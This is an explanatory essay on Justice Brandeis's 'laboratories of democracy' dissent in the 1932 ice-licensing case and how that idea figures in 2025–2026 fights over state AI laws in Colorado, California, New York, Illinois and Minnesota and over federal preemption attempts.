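# "Laboratories of democracy" and the fight over state AI laws

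## What did Brandeis say about states as laboratories?

Americans often call the fifty states "laboratories of democracy". The idea is that under federalism, which divides lawmaking power between a national government and the states, one state can try a new policy and the others can see how it turns out before deciding whether to copy it. People usually credit the idea to Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939. In his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), he called it one of the "happy incidents" of American federalism that a "courageous State" whose citizens agreed could act as a laboratory, trying out novel social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

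Since 2025, opponents of federal attempts to block state AI laws have quoted that sentence, or the slogan that grew out of it, to argue for leaving the states alone. Brandeis was writing about a license to sell ice and trying to persuade other judges, and both facts affect how broadly his sentence applies.

### A dispute over an ice plant

In 1925 Oklahoma declared ice a public business, like gas or water, and made it illegal to manufacture or sell ice without a license from the Corporation Commission. A newcomer had to prove at a hearing that the area needed more ice. If the plants already licensed there could meet the demand, the commission could turn the newcomer away. Firms already in business got their licenses by applying and paying a fee.

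The New State Ice Company had a license and had invested $500,000 in its Oklahoma City business. Ernest Liebmann bought land there and began to build a rival plant without applying for a license, and the company sued to stop him. Liebmann answered that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". Judges of that period read those words as guaranteeing more than fair procedure. They struck down business regulations they found unreasonable, reasoning that such rules invaded the liberty to follow an ordinary trade. Two lower courts sided with Liebmann, and the Supreme Court did too, by six votes to two, in an opinion by Justice George Sutherland. Justice Harlan Stone joined Brandeis's dissent, and Justice Benjamin Cardozo took no part.

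### Why Brandeis would have let the law stand

Brandeis began by arguing that a court should ask only whether Oklahoma's legislators could reasonably have believed that a problem existed and that their remedy would help, not whether the remedy was wise.

Brandeis then reviewed the evidence available to the legislators. The commission had regulated ice plants for 17 years before the 1925 act. It had fixed prices and forbidden short weights, and for some years it had set aside one day a week to hear complaints about ice. It had asked for clearer powers as early as 1911. A witness in the case had found "a semblance of competition" in only six or seven localities, which together held at most 235,000 of the state's roughly two million people. Brandeis thought a legislature could reasonably conclude from this record that the ice business was like a utility, because a second plant in a small town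 added cost without adding many customers, and the resulting price war could ruin the plants and leave the town with worse service.

Brandeis then turned from Oklahoma to the Depression. Some businessmen blamed it on excess capacity and argued that no recovery plan would work unless new investors in crowded industries first had to obtain a certificate like Oklahoma's. "Whether that view is sound nobody knows," Brandeis wrote. He acknowledged that the controls might do more harm than the problem they were meant to fix, that regulators would have to make thousands of decisions, each calling for "some measure of prophecy", and that people are weak and fallible. But trial and error had served the physical sciences well, and people then living could remember saying "as impossible as flying". Brandeis reasoned that because nobody could settle by argument whether such controls worked, somebody would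 have to try them, and judges should not stop the experiment unless the law was "arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable".

The law professor James Gardner (1996), in *The "States-as-Laboratories" Metaphor in State Constitutional Law*, argues that the laboratory metaphor matters less to Brandeis's opinion than people suppose. On his reading, Brandeis wanted to show that this one policy was a rational response to an emergency, which was all that due process required, and never claimed that states had a general right to experiment. Gardner calls the remark that a state could experiment without risk to the others "a kind of last-ditch plea". If the Court must forbid such policies, it should at least not forbid them to governments that can harm only themselves. The layout of the opinion supports Gardner, since the laboratory sentence comes in the last paragraph, after some thirty pages of ice statistics,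 precedents and footnotes.

### The conditions in the sentence

Brandeis set three conditions for a state to serve as a laboratory: the policy must be novel, the state's own citizens must choose it, and it must pose no risk to people elsewhere. Oklahoma's law met some of these conditions better than others.

As far as Brandeis could tell, no state before Oklahoma had made ice a public utility. But states had long required the same kind of licensing certificate for railroads and street railways, and Oklahoma had required it for cotton gins since 1915.

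It is hard to say how far the act was the choice of Oklahoma's citizens rather than of the ice companies. An elected legislature passed it after years of public complaints about those companies; one account that Brandeis cited put the formal complaints at 375 in 1924 alone. But according to a reference entry on the case, *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* (2006), the legislature acted at the request of the major ice firms.

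Ice best supports the part of Brandeis's argument that a state can experiment without risk to other states. Ice is heavy and cheap, and it melts. Brandeis noted that freight was expensive relative to the value of the load, so distant plants could not compete with local ones. If Oklahoma's controls raised prices, Oklahomans would pay them. Much of the argument about state AI laws is over whether the effects of regulating software would also stay within the state.

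In *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law* (2024), University of Texas law professors Golden and Levinson complain that Brandeis never made clear whether "without risk" was a limit on the experiments he had in mind or an assumption about all of them. The limit would be sensible, but the assumption is often false. When Colorado legalized the sale of marijuana, for example, people from neighboring states could buy it there and carry it home, and Nebraska and Oklahoma tried to sue Colorado in the Supreme Court.

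Brandeis's record suggests that he would have accepted the limit. In *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), as Gardner notes, he wrote the opinion striking down Washington State's use of the same kind of certificate, because the state was using it to control carriers that did business across state lines.

### Sutherland's reply

People who quote the dissent seldom mention that the "courageous" experiment was a barrier against new competitors. Sutherland's opinion centered on that barrier. He considered ice an ordinary trade, like the grocer's or the shoemaker's, which a state could regulate to protect public health. But the case before the Supreme Court concerned a company that wanted to keep a rival out, not a rule about purity or overcharging. He wrote that this kind of control "does not protect against monopoly, but tends to foster it".

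Brandeis conceded that the law would foster monopoly. "That, indeed, is its design," he wrote, with a commission there to keep the monopolist in check. The economics are doubtful. On his blog, Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor argues that if large established plants had much lower costs, small newcomers should not have threatened them, and that regulating the price of ice would have been the more natural remedy. Brandeis was more worried about price wars among plants with high fixed costs, a concern Taylor's objection does not fully answer. Still, some suspicion is warranted when an established company asks for protection on its customers' behalf.

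Sutherland also denied that a state could save a law by calling it experimental. He accepted that states could experiment, but not with "certain essentials of liberty". His example was *Near v. Minnesota*, decided the year before, in which the Court had refused to let Minnesota try a form of press censorship. The example was apt because Brandeis had voted with the majority in *Near*, though Sutherland himself had dissented. Gardner calls the reply cogent, and it is hard to see how Brandeis could have disputed the principle. The two men differed over whether the freedom to open an ice plant was one of those essentials.

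Later judges sided with Brandeis on that narrower question. They never formally overruled the ice decision, but they stopped using the due process clause to strike down ordinary business regulation. Sutherland's principle still applies to other liberties. A state law that restricts speech gets no exemption for being an experiment, whether it concerns newspapers or AI.

### Courts and Congress

Brandeis was warning against courts striking down laws under the Fourteenth Amendment, and he asked the Court for restraint. He did not argue in the dissent that Congress should hold back when it disagrees with a state. He claimed the same freedom for Congress as for Oklahoma, writing shortly before the laboratory sentence that there must be "power in the States and the Nation to remould, through experimentation," the country's economic practices.

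Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It is based on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, under which a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, or may not regulate it in a certain way. It is implied when the statute contains no such words but a court infers that it displaces state law. Courts infer this when federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave states no room to regulate ("field preemption"). They also do so when state and federal rules conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do ("conflict preemption"). Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. It may set a federal floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling,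 which they may not exceed.

Congress has broad power to override state regulation. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected Mississippi's challenge to a federal energy statute that affected the regulation of electric utilities. The majority held that Congress may displace state regulation even where this will "curtail or prohibit the States' prerogatives to make legislative choices", and that federal law prevails however strong the local interest. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, agreed that Congress had power over the subject but objected that the statute conscripted state utility commissions into federal service by having them consider federal standards for electricity rates. She also described the fifty states as laboratories for new ideas, applying Brandeis's image to a dispute with Congress rather than with judges.

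The Court's 1932 ruling closed off much more than federal preemption does. After it, no state could license ice plants as Oklahoma had, and as Gardner points out, the same reasoning would have restricted Congress, because the Fifth Amendment also holds the federal government to due process. Under preemption, Congress can still adopt the state's policy for the whole country, and a later Congress can lift the bar. But a federal statute that forbids state rules and supplies none of its own stops state trials as thoroughly as a court order would. Brandeis wanted trials because nobody could know beforehand what would work, and that reason applies whether a court or Congress stops them. His argument can therefore apply to Congress as policy advice, but it does not give states legal protection against Congress.

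Scholars disagree about how Brandeis would have taken the newer use of his words. Golden and Levinson think he would have objected to people using them to steer effort away from national solutions to national problems. They also cite the political scientist Alan Tarr's point that when a laboratory experiment succeeds, everyone adopts the result, so the metaphor leads toward one uniform policy rather than lasting variety among the states. The *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* entry, by contrast, treats the dissent as evidence of Brandeis's devotion to federalism. These readings are compatible, because a judge can value state trials and still expect the nation to act on the results.

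### Where the phrase came from

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made this argument before Brandeis did, in his dissent in *Truax v. Corrigan* (1921), a Supreme Court case about an Arizona law that limited court orders against labor pickets. Holmes objected to using the Fourteenth Amendment to prevent social experiments in the "insulated chambers" provided by the states. "Insulated", like Brandeis's "without risk", implies that one state's experiment won't harm the others. Brandeis wrote a separate dissent in that case, so he knew the argument well, but the work he cited beside the laboratory passage in 1932 was a book by Felix Frankfurter, then a Harvard law professor.

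The laboratory image was in political use even earlier. Barry Popik's *States are the laboratories of democracy* collects dated newspaper examples. In 1911 Woodrow Wilson, then governor of New Jersey, told a luncheon in Dallas that the states were "the political laboratories of a free people", and in the same speech warned against concentrating authority in Washington and against "an artificial uniformity". His remarks are closer to what defenders of state AI laws now mean than anything in the ice dissent. In 1915 an opponent of votes for women used the image as an insult, calling suffrage states laboratories for "freak experiments in legislation". In June 1931, nine months before the ice decision, Governor Albert Ritchie of Maryland called the states "the governmental laboratories of the nation".

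The phrase "laboratories of democracy" appears in none of Brandeis's opinions, as Golden and Levinson note. Nelson Rockefeller used a similar phrase, "laboratories of free government", in 1958. By 1988 the journalist David Osborne had used the exact phrase as the title of a book about state governors, and President Bill Clinton used it in a February 1994 speech to the National Governors' Association. Judges have since applied Brandeis's image to subjects far from the ice business. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted Brandeis's dissent in support of a ruling that a federal agency needed clear authority from Congress before it could push power companies away from coal.

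## What have states tried on AI, and what has been learned?

States can learn from another state's policy only if it takes effect and someone tracks the results. By July 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Two of the most closely watched laws came from Colorado, where legislators wanted to stop automated systems from discriminating against people who apply for jobs, loans and homes, and California, where they were worried about disasters caused by the most capable general-purpose models. In both states, the first bill would have made companies responsible for preventing harm, but the bill that replaced it mostly requires them to disclose information.

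### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made or heavily influenced a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system causes unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race or sex. Developers of these systems, and the "deployers" who used them to make decisions about people, had to take reasonable care to protect the public from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*.

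According to HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, deployers also had to set up a risk-management program, tell people when using a high-risk system, and publish a statement about their systems and the data those systems collected. They had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of a system's risks, every year and within 90 days of any modification. Colorado might have learned from those assessments how automated decisions affected different groups.

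Polis had doubts about the bill when he signed it, and he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. They tried in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose. Both attempts failed, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, recounts in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Legislators agreed only to delay the law until June 30, 2026.

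### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law's new start date, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. On speech, xAI argued that the law would force developers to give up the search for objective truth and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. This is the kind of claim Sutherland had in mind in 1932 when he wrote that states may not experiment with essential liberties. On equal protection, xAI argued that Colorado was writing discrimination into law by exempting discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

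The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, four months after an executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The department objected to the diversity exemption too, and it attacked the law's core duty, to prevent unintentional "disparate impact". A hiring test has a disparate impact if it applies the same rules to everyone but screens out one group more than another. The department argued that a company held responsible for such gaps would end up adjusting its system by race or sex to close them.

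Colorado could have resolved the objection to the exemption by deleting one clause. The objection to disparate impact applies well beyond AI, because federal employment law has restricted unjustified disparate impact since 1971. No judge has ruled on either argument in this case.

Colorado chose not to litigate over the 2024 law while its legislators were rewriting it. Proskauer, a law firm, quotes a court filing in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it. On April 27 a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to investigate or penalize certain violations, whether by xAI or anyone else. The order covers any violation of the 2024 law, or of a replacement passed in the same session, that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case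 continues. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules, and it had not done so by mid-November.

### What Colorado kept and dropped

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14. It passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit probably added urgency, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a state working group had published a proposed replacement on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued.

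The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. The new law drops the earlier law's duty of care, risk-management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, all of which EPIC regards as important protections. The remaining provisions are mostly rights to information and appeal.

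If a landlord uses a scoring tool to help choose tenants, the tool's developer must tell the landlord what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and when not to rely on it. The landlord must tell applicants that the tool is in use. If a low score contributes to a rejection, the landlord has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then have factual errors corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to override the tool, and must look at the underlying evidence without defaulting to the tool's output.

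Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older civil rights laws, and the new act makes clear that using an automated tool is no excuse. It has courts divide fault between developer and deployer, and it generally voids contract terms that would make one company pay damages for the other's discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties and consumer rights, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing.

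### Did anyone run the first experiment?

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law nearly seven weeks before the old law's duties were due to begin, but most of the replacement does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Read literally, the old duties have therefore been on the books since June 30, 2026, though a court order has kept the attorney general from enforcing them. Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of a professional association for privacy specialists, calls the 2024 law "never implemented" in *A view from DC* (2026).

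Colorado learned that a broad duty of care was hard to defend once companies had two years to lobby against it, that an exemption for diversity efforts invited an equal-protection suit, and that nearly all legislators could accept disclosure and appeals. These lessons about drafting and politics come from failed bills, votes and court filings. Other states can't tell from that evidence whether the duty of care would have reduced discrimination or driven employers and software companies away.

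Colorado's replacement act may not produce much better data. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions he has brought and how many chances to fix violations he has offered. Companies must keep records of their compliance for three years, but the act does not make them publish how their decisions differ by race or sex. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and four-tenths of one job for the first year. Colorado could therefore learn how often companies break the disclosure rules, but not whether the rules make decisions fairer.

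### The rules for 2027

The act requires Weiser to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. He published a draft on August 11, circulated a revised one on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Consumer advocates, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules, while the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wanted weaker ones.

One of their disputes is over how to define a tool's influence on a decision. Under the October draft, officials would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the person deciding had looked at its output and the decision agreed with it. The Chamber objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption. The objection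 is fair, although a company could rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer had considered substantial other information. Without some presumption, any company could say that its staff had made up their own minds, and the attorney general would have trouble proving otherwise.

The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Unless the court changes its order, companies will have to comply from January 1, but Weiser will not be able to act on violations from the law's first weeks, and possibly months.

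A more informative test could start on January 1, 2027, when California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan's comparison, both cover hiring, housing, lending, education and health care. California's apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when a tool substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's have no size threshold and also cover tools that assist human judgment. If a recruiter reads a résumé-ranking score together with the application, understands the score and is free to ignore it, the employer may fall under Colorado's rules but not California's. Researchers could compare how applicants fare in the two states, but they would need figures from before 2027 and employers who don't adopt one procedure for both states.

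### California's veto and its second attempt

California legislators have also focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophes, build in a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

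Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a test based on size and cost could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using a model in a risky setting. He wanted rules to rest on evidence about how AI systems behave. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress, and he asked a group of academics for advice.

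A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which singles out the largest models, and adds a test for company size, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bigger change is that SB 53 contains no general duty to prevent catastrophes and doesn't require a shutdown switch or an audit.

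Instead, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

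The act has made companies put their safety plans on record. It is harder to tell whether the plans work. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and the summary will be anonymous and aggregated. The act also exempts the underlying reports from public-records requests. A low count would be hard to interpret because the definition of an incident is narrow. The loss-of-control category, for example, covers only cases that cause death or injury.

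California has since enacted another law, SB 813, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state approve private bodies to certify that developers were managing risks properly, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits. Legislators later amended the bill, so its original terms illustrate the idea but don't establish what the law now requires. Certification of this kind would at least add outside checks, which SB 53 lacks.

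### What New York and Illinois copied

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law closely mirrors California's law and New York's amended law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that Illinois also uses California's $500 million revenue threshold.

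States have changed some provisions from one law to the next. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office to oversee developers. California's governor vetoed a bill that required audits. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of industry pressure, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois then adopted one, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

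The Illinois audit checks only whether a company has followed its own published framework, so a company that passes could have a weaker framework than one that fails. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities regulation, in which the government makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. Still, an outsider with access to a company's internal records should be able to catch broken promises that readers of the published framework would miss.

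Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws together create a problem. Levi and colleagues see an emerging "patchwork", the critics' word for differing state rules that one company must follow at the same time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes "a de facto national framework". The second description fits frontier models better so far, because a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will have met most of the other states' requirements. "Patchwork" better describes the rules on automated decisions, where Colorado and California disagree even about which tools to regulate.

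The dates also make it unlikely that New York and Illinois were copying a proven success when they adopted California's wording and political compromise. New York acted before California's law had taken effect. The Illinois legislature passed its bill in May 2026, when California's law was less than five months old and the state had not yet published any summary of incidents. Audits may eventually provide something closer to a test, but Illinois will not require them until January 2028. Even then, the few companies audited in Illinois will be largely the same ones that operate in California and New York, so there will be no unaudited group for comparison.

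### Costs and effects

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws has reduced discrimination or made a catastrophe less likely. Measured compliance costs are also missing, and they could hardly exist yet in Colorado because no company has had to operate under an enforceable version of either of the state's laws. Estimates made before 2027 are forecasts or, at best, records of what companies have spent preparing.

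The Chamber of Commerce complains that Weiser's department has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The Chamber has an obvious interest, but the complaint is reasonable because officials are setting deadlines without a public estimate of the work involved. Anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication in the state register, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. That analysis would still be a prediction. To learn the actual costs, someone would have to survey companies after they had complied, preferably including small ones that stopped using the tools.

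Some narrower laws may produce useful evidence sooner. In 2026 Colorado also passed a chatbot law that requires operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. From 2027 operators must report every year to the attorney general, who can demand figures on how well their safeguards work. Since October 1, 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut employers who file the legally required notice of a large layoff have had to disclose whether AI was involved. Connecticut will have a count of their answers, though employers may answer cautiously or wrongly.

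## How has Washington tried to block state AI laws?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Republicans tried twice in 2025 to attach such a measure to a larger bill, and President Donald Trump then turned to lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies. The first attempt in Congress came in May 2025, when Colorado's original AI law had not yet taken effect and California's SB 53 was still a bill.

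### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed H.R. 1, a budget bill that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It contained a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", with a few exceptions.

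The moratorium's definitions were broad. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), which defends the proposal, quotes its definition of an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and "materially influence[s]" a human decision. The tenant-scoring and résumé-ranking tools that Colorado and California regulate would fit that definition. Colorado Governor Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI law a year earlier, supported the moratorium.

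States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. They could also have enforced generally applicable laws, which treat AI the same way as other technology that does the same job. For example, a state's ordinary ban on lending discrimination would have remained enforceable, but a rule requiring impact assessments only from lenders that use AI probably would not. The bill did not define "regulating", so courts would have had to settle many cases in between.

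The moratorium contained no new federal rules to replace the state ones. Frazier and Thierer point out that existing law would still have applied and that Congress had deregulated this way before, as when it stopped states from regulating airline fares in 1978. Bullock replies in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the airline statute covered only "rates, routes, or services". It left states free to make rules about airport zoning, lost luggage and much else. He is right that the AI provision was far broader, since it covered nearly everything a state might want to require of AI in particular.

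### Why 99 senators voted to remove it

The moratorium's backers put it in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that have no effect on the federal budget, or only an incidental one, from reconciliation bills. Opponents argued that the moratorium was about state power rather than money.

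Senate Republicans responded by tying the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states money to expand internet service. Only states that accepted new BEAD funds would have had to observe the moratorium. This connected it to federal spending and, at least on paper, let states keep their AI laws by turning the money down. During the negotiations, Republicans also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", added exceptions and cut it from ten years to five.

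Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort, agreed on the five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on imitations of performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon decided the exceptions were too weak and backed out. She joined Democrats in proposing an amendment to delete the whole provision, and the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, with Cruz voting in favor.

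The vote overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the provision was heading for defeat, and Republicans who liked the idea had little reason to vote for that version while trying to pass the rest of the budget. Many still called preemption a priority, as Bullock notes, and they tried again less than five months later.

### The defense bill

On November 20, 2025, Republicans began trying to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. They had not published their text when Bullock wrote about it four days later, so outsiders could not tell which state laws it would override or whether it would set federal rules in their place.

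The defense bill was not a reconciliation bill, so Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Bullock thought they would have to offer some federal AI rules to win those votes, and would probably fail. In early December, House leaders gave up on including preemption, and Congress passed the bill without it.

### Trump's executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He called on Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told his administration to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress did so.

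The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the president's policy. The task force could argue that a law interfered with interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal regulations, or was unlawful for some other reason. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a review identifying onerous state laws, including any that made AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Officials could try to place the reporting duties in California's SB 53 in the second category, but a court would decide whether they were unconstitutional.

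Trump also used federal money as leverage. As far as federal law allowed, states with laws on the commerce secretary's list were to lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment funds", the money left after paying to build networks. The Senate's moratorium had relied on the same program, but Congress had not voted for this condition. Other agencies had to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law the administration objected to might have to sign an agreement not to enforce it during the grant period, which could suspend the law without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

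Two independent regulators also received instructions. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when its statute overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

Finally, Trump told two advisers to draft legislation for Congress. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center issues, or how states buy and use AI themselves. These exceptions applied only to the advisers' proposal, so the task force could still challenge a child-safety law.

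### Why a president can't displace state law alone

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not presidential policy. A president can override a state law only by using a power that comes from the Constitution or Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts comply with an international court's ruling. Agency rules can likewise preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency the authority to make them.

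Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, made this argument four days after Trump signed the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes him as writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order's text fits that view. In it, Trump told officials to sue, review grants and write proposals, all "consistent with applicable law", and did not declare any state law void.

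The order could still discourage states from legislating. Even a state that expects to win in court has to pay for the lawsuit and may not want to risk its grants. The White House has also pressured state legislators directly. It called a Utah bill "unfixable", and the sponsor, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, withdrew it earlier in 2026. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, his proposal would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He plans to bring it back next session.

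### Accuracy as a ground for preemption

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication about online marketing, this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

The FTC took up the same Colorado law on July 1, nearly four months after Trump's deadline, when its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the proposal treats it as potentially deceptive for a company to steer an AI system toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones, instead of what users asked for or would reasonably expect. A company could not obey both the FTC and a state that required it to do this. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the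 output of their AI models" to advance the state's ideology. The commission considers such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

That is a standard general statement about conflicts between state and federal law, but it is much less clear that Colorado's law created a conflict. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, not to give false answers. A score for a job applicant is a prediction, and correcting a bias in it may make it more accurate. The FTC's theory is also about undisclosed goals, so a company might satisfy both governments by telling users what it had adjusted. Colorado had also replaced the law seven weeks before the vote.

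EPIC told the FTC that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) agreed that the commission could not displace state AI laws when Congress had not done so. It also objected on First Amendment grounds that federal officials would be deciding which AI outputs were accurate enough. In late November the policy statement was still a proposal, and even a final version would not bind courts as a statute does.

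### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

Minnesota's law bars the operators of websites, apps and software from letting users turn ordinary photographs of identifiable people into realistic fake nudes, with penalties of up to $500,000. The state senate passed it unanimously and only one house member did not support it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS Minnesota.

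xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before Minnesota's law took effect, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The company said it already prohibited users from making these images, but could be liable under the law whenever a user succeeded, whether or not it knew. Minnesota answered that it was trying to stop a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with AI products such as xAI's Grok Imagine.

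On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without joining the case. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Its support for xAI was more limited than in Colorado, where it had become a party and asked the court to stop enforcement.

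On September 4, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He found that xAI had waited too long to ask and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons.

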